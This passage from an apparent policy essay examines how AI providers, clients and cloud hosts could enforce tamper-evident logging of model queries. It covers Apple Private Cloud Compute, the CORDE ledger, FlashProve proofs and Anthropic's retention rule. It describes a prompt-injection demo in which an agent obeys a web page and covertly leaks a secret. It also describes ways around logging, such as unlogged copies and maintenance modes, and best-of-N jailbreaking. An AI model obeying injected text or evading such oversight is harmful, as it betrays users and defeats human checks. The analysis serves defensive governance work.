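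For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book flights, shop and post in a forum. They switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent seven AI agents to the site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six agents completed their tasks.

The researchers' own software recognised all seven agents by their behaviour. For example, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the 56 students who did the same tasks moved their mice continuously. When the software used both behaviour and browser details, its accuracy levelled off after about a minute. That might be soon enough for a long shopping session but too late to stop a single payment. None of the agents was trying to hide, and the researchers expect later ones to imitate people better.

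Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a valid signature confirms the identity an operator claims but doesn't prove that a language model is taking part, because an ordinary script could use the same key. They propose giving visitors a reading puzzle that a model can solve and a simple script can't; eight models answered 96.5% correctly. The puzzle could help a website admit agents while keeping out cruder bots, but it would not expose an agent that poses as a person, since that agent would never volunteer to take it.

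Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency* names Certificate Transparency as a model for making bot identities public. A register of identities would not cover prompts, but the protocol could carry a log receipt because the standard it is built on lets an operator sign extra fields. The receipt would have to include a hash of the specific action. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could log one harmless prompt and attach its receipt to everything the agent did afterwards.

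### Why some rules held and others stalled

| System | Who refuses | What they check | How far it reaches | How it became a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | The go command | A public log | Public modules, unless the user opts out | Default since 2019 |
| npm and PyPI attestations | Hardly anyone | A signature, also logged | 6 of the top 50 npm packages (2026); about 5% of the top 360 PyPI projects (2024) | It hasn't; publishers choose |
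| Route-origin validation | Individual networks | A signature | 67% of routes signed (2026); far fewer networks check | Each network chooses |
| DNSSEC | Resolvers | A signature | About a third of users; about 5% of .com names | Owners and resolvers choose |
| Gmail and Yahoo rules | Two mail providers | A signature or server list | All mail to their users, with more demands on bulk senders | Phased from February 2024 |
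| Apple notarisation | macOS | A ticket from Apple | Downloaded Mac programs | Phased, 2019 to 2020 |
| Windows driver signing | Windows | Microsoft's signature | New drivers, with exemptions for old ones | Windows release in 2016 |
| Android verification | Certified phones | The developer's registered identity | Four countries; worldwide from January 2027 | Phased from September 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | Websites and content networks | A signature | 1 of 30 agents signed (2025 index) | Each website chooses |

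Of these systems, only Go's requires recipients to check a public log before accepting anything. Attestations are also logged, but hardly any recipients check for them. The other systems rely on a signature, a list or a company's own register, so they can identify a culprit who used a real name but cannot reveal what someone signed in private.

Nearly all of these recipients meet two of the five conditions behind the browser's refusal: they can check an item before it takes effect, and checking takes little effort. Refusal also generally destroys the item's value, since an email that never arrives or a driver that won't load is useless to whoever made it. The clearest difference is coverage. Apple, Google and Microsoft each controlled an entry point that others could not avoid, and could set a date by which everyone who used it had to comply. No network operator, resolver or website can do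 that alone, except perhaps the largest carriers.

The five conditions don't cover how to begin, which is the difficulty that stopped npm. If a party starts refusing while most honest items still lack proof, it mainly hurts honest people, and its own customers complain. The successful enforcers therefore made compliance nearly automatic before they began to refuse. Go's server did the logging, bulk-mail companies configured signatures for their clients, and a few certificate authorities logged on behalf of millions of websites. Long notice and partial penalties got many of the stragglers to comply.

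AI companies could solve this problem more easily than package registries have. A few providers serve most customers of frontier models and control the software that would request the receipts, so almost all honest customer use could be logged before anyone refused unlogged use. Providers could phase this in by first counting requests without receipts, then delaying them, and finally blocking them.

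The rule would have to treat a missing receipt as a failure. Route validation and DNSSEC let unsigned items through, but they still help owners who sign, because a signature makes a forgery detectable. Unlogged inference has no such owner, and the people whom a secret prompt might harm cannot sign anything in advance that would make the model's answer invalid. A system that rejected only false receipts would therefore let through a plotter who supplied none.

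A volume threshold like Gmail's could partly solve the problem of recognising agents. A bank or code host could demand receipts, or some proof that a person is present, from any account that acts faster than a person plausibly could, without having to decide whether a model was behind each request. A plotter could spread the work over many accounts, as spammers do, but opening and running them takes effort and leaves traces.

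Overrides are harder to adapt to privileged access to AI models. Apple and Google can let people bypass a warning because the rule mainly protects the person bypassing it. The person asking for an exception to logging may be the one the log is meant to catch. A company would still need a way to keep its models running if the log failed, but an executive should not be able to use that override alone or without a record.

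Like Chrome's checks, these mostly don't apply to private work. Go users exempt private modules, and Mac programmers run their own builds without Apple's notarization ticket. The checks that come closest to covering an AI company's in-house use are run by outsiders whose products are essential to the company, as Windows is to a driver developer.

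## Can clients check that a provider logs their queries, and refuse if it does not?

A client, the app or program that sends a prompt to a model, can refuse unlogged use before it happens by not sending the prompt. Apple's devices already withhold data from servers that cannot show they run approved software. The same technique could enforce logging, but Apple uses it to guarantee that nobody keeps a record.

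### How Apple's devices choose a server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone or Mac. The server must decrypt a prompt before a large model can process it, and customers of most AI services have only the company's word that nobody copies the prompt at that point. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes replacing that promise with a check run by the user's device.

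1. Apple records a hash of every software release for its servers in a transparency log. It also publishes the software itself, within 90 days at the latest, so that researchers can inspect it.
2. When a request needs the cloud, the device obtains a short list of servers that are likely to be free.
3. Each server provides a remote attestation of the software it is running, along with a public key. The matching private key cannot leave the server's security chip.
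4. The device compares each attestation with the log and encrypts the request only to servers whose software appears there.
5. The chosen server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

If an Apple device finds inconsistencies in the Private Cloud Compute log, it doesn't send the request and shows an alert. Apple tells users that the device will send requests again only once the problem is resolved. Private Cloud Compute therefore fails closed, whereas Chrome stops checking for signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) when its list of logs is too old.

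The log records Apple's software releases, not users' questions. The servers have no general-purpose logging tool, and only a small set of pre-approved measurements can leave them. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows it is valid without identifying the user, and a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. Someone investigating misuse would therefore find no record of who had asked what.

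A device could apply the same check to software that does keep records. Researchers would inspect the published code to confirm that it sends each prompt to a log before running the model, and devices would refuse any server running other code. The provider would also find it harder to turn off logging secretly. Apple's servers have no remote access that would let staff load extra code, so removing the logging step would require a new release. Devices would reject that release until its hash appeared in the public log of software, where outsiders could see it and ask what had changed.

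### The extension to Google's data centres

Apple at first ran these servers only in its own data centres and on its own chips. In 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud for new models it had developed using technology from Google's Gemini family. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of protection in the new hardware, from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip.

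According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish all of it for inspection. Apple added safeguards for machines it does not own. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, to guard against tampering before installation. If an attacker could use a component to extract user data, that component's attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's signature would not be enough. Apple phased these protections in over a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

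The extension shows that a client can check a server in a rented data centre, which matters because many AI companies rent theirs. However, the new ledger lists only machines, so there is still no list of requests.

### Recording data before it leaves

Agents don't fit easily into a system that lets nothing out except the answer, because to be useful they have to search the web and call other companies' services. Each call may reveal part of the user's prompt. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, by Shumpei Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany, presents a system called CORDE that allows such calls. Data derived from a user's prompt can leave the TEE only after the software records its exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason for sending it in a tamper-evident log that the user can read. The same rule applies to data sent to the provider, for instance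 to investigate a fault.

CORDE runs the agent and its model in one TEE and the log, called a ledger, in another. Before the agent searches the web, its software sends the ledger a declaration containing the exact search. The software lets the search leave the TEE only after the ledger confirms that it has added the declaration to its permanent history. This is stricter than Certificate Transparency, which accepts a log's promise to add an entry.

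The researchers wrote a library to stop programmers from breaking this order by accident. It wraps everything derived from a prompt in a container that the rest of the program cannot send. After the ledger confirms a declaration, the library issues a version that the program can send once, and only to the declared recipient. An automatic checker took under eight minutes to search the agent's code and its outside libraries for ways around the rule.

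In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number, asked it not to share the number with anyone outside, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an attacker's instruction to send the number to another address. The agent obeyed, and its reply mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could discover it because the declaration contained the whole outgoing request.

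### Tying a service to one log

A dishonest provider could get around such a log without altering any entries. It could run two ledgers with identical software, record everything in one and show users the other. Both would pass remote attestation, because attestation identifies the software on a machine but not which copy received the records.

CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger a unique key pair, which the ledger generates inside its TEE when it first starts. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the public key, *pk*<sub>L</sub>, identifies the ledger. Before sending a prompt, the client checks the attested software of the service that runs the model, the ledger's software, and the *pk*<sub>L</sub> the service is tied to. The service can't switch to another ledger while running. When the user later retrieves the records, the client checks their signatures against the same *pk*<sub>L</sub>,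 so records from a different ledger fail the check.

The client can also tell whether it has received every record. The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively from 1. The client sends a fresh random value with its request, and the ledger signs that value together with the latest number, *n*. A client that receives valid records for every number from 1 to *n* has them all, and the signed random value shows that the response is not an old one. A provider can still block access to the records, but the user then sees an error instead of a list with entries missing.

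A provider could also try to get around the ledger by reopening a saved conversation on a server tied to a different one. To prevent this, the ledger holds the key that decrypts saved conversations and releases it only to servers that run the approved software and are tied to the same *pk*<sub>L</sub>.

All this slowed the agent down very little. The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. The average task involved between 18 and 19 outside calls, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of 0.8 seconds or roughly 0.5% of the task's time. With a model ten times as fast, that share would rise to about 5%. Declarations did not change what the agent did, and all 13,402 requests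 that reached the simulated services matched a declaration.

### Logging every query

CORDE would not record the executive's request, described earlier, for a plan to seize power, because an encrypted reply to the person who asked does not count as a disclosure. To log every query, the software would have to make its declaration before the prompt reached the model, rather than when data left the TEE. It would record who was asking, when, which model they were using and a hash of the prompt, then wait for the ledger's confirmation before running the model.

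A single ledger might be too slow to record every query a large provider receives. The researchers' ledger, which ran on three small virtual machines, levelled off at about 880 entries a second, or 76 million a day. A provider that handled a billion prompts a day would need roughly 13 times that capacity. It could split the entries among several ledgers, as the researchers suggest doing for separate customers, but an auditor would then also need proof that the list of ledgers was complete.

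The log would also need different readers. CORDE lets users read only their own records, and the provider only those addressed to it, because the log exists to protect users from the provider. If a log is meant to expose misuse by a user, someone other than that user must be able to read it, such as an outside auditor. The entries would need to be numbered across all users so that the auditor could spot a gap. Someone outside the company would also have to vouch for users' identities. CORDE assumes the provider can't impersonate its users, but an executive might be able to have an account created in someone else's name.

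CORDE also assumes that a provider won't do anything users could detect, because users who see an error may stop trusting the service. That is reasonable for a company selling to the public. But if the executive is both the user and the person in charge of the provider, the user who sees the error is the plotter.

Most honest customers wouldn't insist on logging, and many businesses demand zero data retention. Employers are more likely to refuse unlogged use, because they want to know what their staff do and can control the software on work computers. A bank or ministry could configure its machines to send prompts only to servers that had attested that they run logging software. Employees could get around this by using a personal phone, but probably not for work that needs confidential data held on a locked-down machine.

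To avoid some of the conflict with privacy, the attested software could delete the prompt after answering and log only a hash of it. Anyone could uncover a short prompt by hashing likely guesses, so the software would need to add a random value before hashing and give that value to the customer. Outsiders could then count the queries without reading them, but an investigator would need the customer's help to learn what a query contained.

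### The failures at Phala and NEAR AI

Remote attestation can show that a server started with the published software, but clients must still insist on it, and somebody must check that the software is safe. Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell AI inference inside TEEs, had problems with one or other of these steps in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in the same month that it was testing private inference, so such weaknesses may soon affect many more people.

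The security researcher HD Moore revealed the breach at Phala by planting fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watching for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) records that the reseller then dropped three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring system outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A developer had already reported similar bypasses in Phala's live service. An insider trying to avoid a usage log would look for the equivalent, a maintenance mode that skips logging.

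NEAR AI's weakness was inside the TEE. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models, and could then run code on one server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those customers had sent in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from an older system and reached 18 agents that were not running in a TEE. The report points out that confidential computing protects data from whoever operates the machine, but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

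Customers might not have learned of this from an attestation, because the approved software itself contained the flaw. If a usage log had depended on that server, an attacker who could run code there might have used the model without being logged, while clients still saw a valid attestation.

Because NEAR AI publishes its code, volunteers had been able to look for such flaws. One of them, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every release of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noted that the controls later used in the attack required no password, and in September that a single intermediary program shielded them from outside requests. It did not notice that one of the controls could run an attacker's code, or that the intermediary had a flaw that let outside requests through.

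In four reviews since March, volunteers including Miller also overlooked a weakness at Venice, which resells private inference. An independent researcher known as KTibow later showed, from the same code, that someone inside Venice could replace the key used to encrypt answers and then read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services run on, in 2025, and of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting bugs in it. Apple does pay researchers who find flaws in Private Cloud Compute.

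Reviewing logging software is harder than monitoring certificate logs. Domain owners only have to look for certificates they never requested, while a software reviewer has to find any path through a large and changing program by which a prompt could reach the model unrecorded. Publishing the code makes such a review possible, but someone has to pay for a thorough one.

### Proving which model answered

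A mathematical proof can show which model produced an answer, even to a client who does not trust the server's hardware or software. It would reveal whether a provider had quietly passed the request to a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that attaches such a proof to each answer. The proof is a zkSNARK, which a client can check without repeating the calculation or seeing secret inputs such as the model's weights.

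The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, it then proves that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters and public weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, was 18.78 megabytes, and a client needed about 17 to 21 seconds to check it. Inference with proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

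The developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts true claims, rejects false ones and does not reveal secret information. Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly, so people still have to compare the three by hand.

None of this shows that anyone logged the request. The proof establishes that running the model with the committed weights on the prompt gives the answer. That is true whether or not anyone recorded the prompt, so a provider could attach a valid proof to every answer without logging any prompts.

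Developers could extend the proof to cover a log's signature on a hash of *x*. The client wouldn't gain much, because it knows the prompt and could check the signature directly. A bank that received an instruction from an agent might gain more, since it could learn, without seeing the prompt, that the prompt was logged and that a particular model had acted on it.

Proofs could also help auditors catch false entries. An insider might log a harmless prompt with the answer to a harmful one, but could not prove that the logged prompt produced that answer. If an auditor demanded proofs for one in a thousand entries, chosen at random, the provider's computing costs would rise by only about 7%. But auditors cannot select a query that was never logged, and an insider who wants only the answer has no reason to produce a proof.

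### Copies that no client contacts

The checks in Private Cloud Compute cover the servers that a device is about to use. CORDE ties one service to one ledger, and a FlashProve proof covers a single answer. A client cannot use any of them to find out whether the same weights are also running somewhere else. A company could log every customer query and still run a second copy of the model, without logging, for a few executives. Customers' clients could not refuse the second copy because they would never connect to it.

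The second copy would not need much hardware. In Anthropic's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick ran without proofs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in one server. A frontier model may need more, but a few plotters would need far less capacity than a company's customers do. Apple's hardware ledger would not help either, because it lists the machines that belong to the system, and a machine outside the system would not show up as missing.

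Even careful checking can't show clients that no unlogged copy of the weights exists anywhere. A better approach would be to make copied weights unusable without logging. CORDE already does something similar with saved conversations, which only a server tied to the right ledger can decrypt. If someone outside the AI company held a key to the weights and released it only to such a server, a stolen or duplicated file would be useless by itself. The key holder could then refuse unlogged use, but the protection would fail if anyone at the company had kept an unencrypted copy.

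## What happened when Anthropic required retained records for its strongest models?

An AI company can refuse its own customers without special cryptography, because it runs the model they want to use. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, available only to customers who allowed their prompts and the answers to be retained for 30 days. This is the closest yet to a real test of refusing unlogged use, and Anthropic loosened the rule within three months.

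Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable widely, with extra safeguards concerning cyberattacks and biology, and offers Mythos only to approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the record-retention requirement applied to both on every platform that offered them. Ordinary consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The requirement affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after replying. These organisations could keep using older Claude models under ZDR, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

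### How Amazon Bedrock blocked requests

Some organisations reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which AWS runs models from several developers. AWS's *Data retention* documentation describes four settings, or modes, which run from least to most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

In the first mode, AWS stores nothing. In the second, each model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data to prevent abuse. The third also allows AWS staff to read prompts and answers, and the fourth allows AWS to pass them to the model's developer. Every model has a list of the modes it accepts. Bedrock handles each request as follows.

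1. It looks up the mode that the customer has set for the project. If there is none, it uses the mode for the customer's whole account in that region, and failing that, the model's default.
2. It compares this mode with the model's list.
3. If the mode is too low, Bedrock returns an error and the model never runs.

Fable 5 doesn't accept the two lowest modes, so Bedrock rejects requests to it until the customer opts in. But Bedrock doesn't keep records for every model, even when the customer's setting permits it. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, accepts all four modes, and AWS stores nothing from it under any of them.

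Bedrock checks only that the customer has given permission. Unlike a log receipt for a single certificate, a Bedrock setting covers every request in a project and doesn't prove that anyone stored a given prompt. The lack of proof matters little while AWS stores the prompts and has no reason to skip any, but it would matter a great deal if the party storing them had something to hide.

In June, the only mode on Fable 5's list was provider_data_share. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, no earlier model on Bedrock had required customers to let their data leave AWS. AWS later changed the requirement so that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, need only aws_review, under which AWS keeps the records for up to 30 days and its own staff do any review. The provider_data_share mode still satisfies the requirement, but AWS no longer sends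 anything to developers under it.

### Customers who would not be recorded

Customers could use the same modes to refuse Anthropic's terms. An administrator can write one policy that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing a mode other than "none", which prevents them from using Fable 5 through Bedrock. A milder policy that permits storage but forbids human review also rules out Fable 5.

A company can use these controls to forbid records everywhere, but it can't use the retention mode to require records for a model that accepts "none". The setting was evidently designed for customers who wanted less retention.

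Administrators who wanted a guardrail against retention had to act quickly, because the command for changing the retention mode became available in the same minute as the models, with no warning to customers' security teams. AWS also recorded these changes under a new label that existing alerts could miss. "The guardrail didn't even get a footnote," complained Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ. He recommended banning retention except in accounts that had an approved use and a signed data agreement.

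Microsoft was the best-known company to limit its use of Fable 5. On 10 June, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report that Microsoft was restricting employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. According to the Free Press Journal, Microsoft blocked Fable 5 from the model menu in its internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models because they ran under ZDR. Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to its own customers through its Foundry service, so it evidently objected to a record of its own work rather than to the model.

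The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retained records would have included its secret questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use the model. These accounts show that some customers gave up the model rather than have their data retained, but not how much business Anthropic lost. A separate US government order took both models off the market from 12 June until 1 July, so the original rule was in force for little more than two months.

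### Misuse that one request does not reveal

Anthropic already had software that examined each incoming request. It argued that it also needed stored records because some attacks look harmless one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns can be spread across many sessions and accounts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gave a simple example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

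*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stolen credentials also give honest customers a reason to want monitoring, since a thief using a bank's account looks like the bank until somebody notices a change in behaviour.

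The case for keeping records for a full month is weaker for some of these examples. Someone trying hundreds of versions of a prompt may finish within an hour, and software that stored prompts for a day would catch that, but catching slow campaigns requires the full month.

Critics could accept all of this and still object to the rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold other people's confidential information, and they have to protect it even when a supplier has a good reason for wanting a copy. Under the June version, companies that used Bedrock had to treat Anthropic as a new processor of their data, which meant amending agreements and checking the legal basis for each use. InfoQ quotes one commenter who had health data and a suitable agreement with AWS but none that covered Anthropic. Farris worried that European companies' records would come within reach of American legal demands.

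Anthropic's customers mostly described the retention requirement as a heavy burden, because they had to notify their own customers of each new supplier, update contracts, and control who could see material such as privileged legal papers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and reports that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and European data protection law. That claim is too broad, since companies routinely and lawfully store confidential data with outside suppliers.

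Data that a company stores for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data.

Anthropic tried to limit the risk from its own staff. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag. The system logged each access, and according to Anthropic, reviewers could not suppress or change the log entries. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Its general policy allowed it to keep flagged ones for up to two years.

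### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's retreat

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". A week later, OpenAI publicly declined to adopt a similar rule.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that approved business customers could keep ZDR for its most capable models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some misuse shows up only across several requests, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for such misuse. The prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software scans related conversations. If the software finds a likely threat, OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and how serious it seems. The customer gets the full alert and can choose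 to share the conversation, for instance to appeal against a penalty. The one standing exception is for images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images for human review because the law requires it to report such material.

The next day, Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of records on their own cloud infrastructure. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had been developing the change for months with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's offer is very unlikely to have given Anthropic the idea, though it may have affected when and how Anthropic announced the plan.

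Anthropic made the change official on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which introduced a system much like OpenAI's. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys, while automated software checks for signs of serious misuse over a rolling window. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

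Anthropic conceded more in that interim arrangement than in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves the record to a different owner, but the interim arrangement left no record to search for patterns later. Anthropic still screened each request as it arrived.

The public beta began in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The beta worked on Anthropic's platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry support still to come. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses and can be retrieved by the customer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your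 Claude logs stay in your cloud* had pointed out in September that customers would need staff to handle these alerts.

Anthropic still requires at least 30 days of retention by default on every platform. Its current terms, set out in *Covered Models*, also apply to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. For a limited time, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications, as a step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This option does not extend to the Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

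OpenAI's terms are less generous than its August announcement suggests. It also keeps ordinary business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval for ZDR. Even then, OpenAI can remove a model from ZDR for particular customers after written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people do not read unless the law requires it. It can instead keep conversations flagged by its software and have staff read them if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ended up with fairly similar policies, in which they keep records by default and exempt customers they approve.

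### Who holds the record

| Arrangement | What it records | Who holds the record | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule on Bedrock, June | Prompts and answers for 30 days | Anthropic | Automated systems; approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's rule on Bedrock, later version | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS, including its human reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | Prompts and answers over a rolling window | The customer | The customer; automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud host |
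| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers from related requests | The customer | The customer; OpenAI's automated systems |
| ZDR alone | No prompts or answers after the reply | Nobody | Nobody |

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that in the two newer systems, the provider's employees cannot read the content but its software can. This limits what "zero retention" means here, because a customer still has to trust that the software sends out nothing more than an alert. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, Pogorelec explains, the cloud company runs Anthropic's safeguards and the data stays in the cloud company's environment, so customers there have to trust the cloud company instead.

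Customer custody suits some kinds of misuse better than others. If a junior bank employee uses Claude to plan a fraud, the bank's security team is probably the best recipient of the alert, because it knows what the employee's job involves. But if the head of a security ministry uses the ministry's account to plan an unlawful seizure of power, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends the alert to the ministry, where the people who read it answer to the plotter. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the alert and could cut the ministry off, though it couldn't see the plan.

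A customer that holds the only copy of the records could also delete it. To detect tampering without holding any readable prompts, the provider could keep a signed root hash of the records and refuse further requests if the stored records no longer matched it.

### Why a lone refuser loses customers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Anthropic's worry about competitors. Two AI firms, A and B, sell equally good models to 100 customers who dislike being recorded, and each customer is worth one point.

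- If both firms offer ZDR, they get 50 customers each.
- If both require records, 20 customers give up on such models altogether and the firms get 40 each.
- If only one requires records, it keeps 20 customers and its rival gets the other 80.
- A firm that requires records also gains 15 points, because it catches misuse that would have cost it money or reputation.

Each cell gives A's points first, then B's.

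| | B requires records | B offers ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires records** | 55, 55 | 35, 80 |
| **A offers ZDR** | 80, 35 | 50, 50 |

If B requires records, A gets 80 points by offering ZDR and 55 by requiring records too. If B offers ZDR, A gets 50 by matching it and 35 by requiring records. A therefore does better with ZDR whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both offer ZDR and get 50 points each, although each would have got 55 if both had required records.

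The result depends on *s*, the amount a firm gains from catching misuse. A firm that requires records alone gets 20 + *s* instead of 50, so it benefits only if *s* is above 30. If both firms require records, each gets 40 + *s* instead of 50, so both benefit if *s* is above 10. When *s* is between 10 and 30, each firm would welcome a rule that bound both of them but would lose by adopting it alone. Most victims of a cyberattack are outside the firm, so the firm probably gains less from catching misuse than society does.

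Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes sense in these terms as a way to keep some monitoring while losing fewer customers. Suppose it drives away only 5 of a firm's 50 customers and is worth 10 points instead of 15, because the customer controls the evidence. A firm that adopts it alone gets 45 + 10 = 55, more than the 50 it would get from ZDR, so it doesn't need its rival to follow.

Real customers switch providers less readily than the ones in the example. A company may accept retained records to get a better model, and moving software to another provider costs money. That may be why Anthropic could hold out at all. Still, Anthropic's customers could take their work to OpenAI, whereas a website that disliked Chrome's policy couldn't move its visitors to another browser.

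### Records of customers, not of insiders

Anthropic's rule applied to organisations that bought access to its models. It did not cover Anthropic's own staff, who could use the models without going through Bedrock. Even if it had, the records would have been little use to outsiders, because they were private and Anthropic would normally have deleted them after a month.

Anthropic came closest to recording insiders with its log of reviewers, the employees who open customers' conversations. The log is based on the sound principle that the people it records should not be able to edit it. A similar log could cover employees who run the models, but Anthropic would still write and guard it.

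The retreat doesn't show that a log of insiders' use would fail for the same reason. Customers objected because a supplier would hold their secrets, and they could threaten to leave. An AI company already owns the prompts its staff write at work, and an engineer who dislikes the log can't take the company's unreleased model to a competitor. Resistance would come instead from executives who don't want outsiders to learn about their research, and who have the authority to switch the log off.

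## Could cloud hosts and resellers refuse to serve unlogged models?

Anthropic runs Claude on computers that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Just as Anthropic made its customers accept retained records, a cloud host could make logging a condition of renting its machines, which could stop the executive's request for a plan to seize power. This would be difficult because a host knows a lot about who rents a machine but little about what the machine is doing.

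### What a host can see

A host has at least its customers' billing details and basic technical data on their hardware use, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It therefore knows who pays, how many chips the account uses and for how long. It can also see how much data enters and leaves the machines and where the data goes, although encryption usually hides the contents. It can probably tell whether a large job is training or inference and estimate how many calculations the job took.

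This data doesn't show what the prompts contain or whether someone has removed the model's safeguards. Heim and colleagues concluded that hosts could not check such details without looking at the customer's code or data. The account doesn't identify individuals either, since a developer's executive and its millions of paying users all appear to the host as one customer, the developer.

On an ordinary rented machine, a dishonest host could read the memory because it controls the hardware. If the customer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), the host can still see the account, the chip-hours and the volume of traffic, but it can't read the prompts or the weights. But the host can ask for a remote attestation of the software, as Apple's devices do before they send data to Google's data centres.

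### The case for giving hosts the job

Governments already make private companies enforce rules on their customers. Banks must identify account holders and act against illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. Heim and colleagues propose a similar role for cloud hosts, which would secure models against theft, keep records of computer use, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Few companies can host a frontier model, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could supervise those hosts instead of relying on what developers say about themselves.

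The researchers rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, since hosts do it routinely. In 2024, however, hosts could not refuse to run a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data. Log receipts would partly solve this problem, because a host could disconnect any customer who didn't supply one and would not have to work out what the customer was running.

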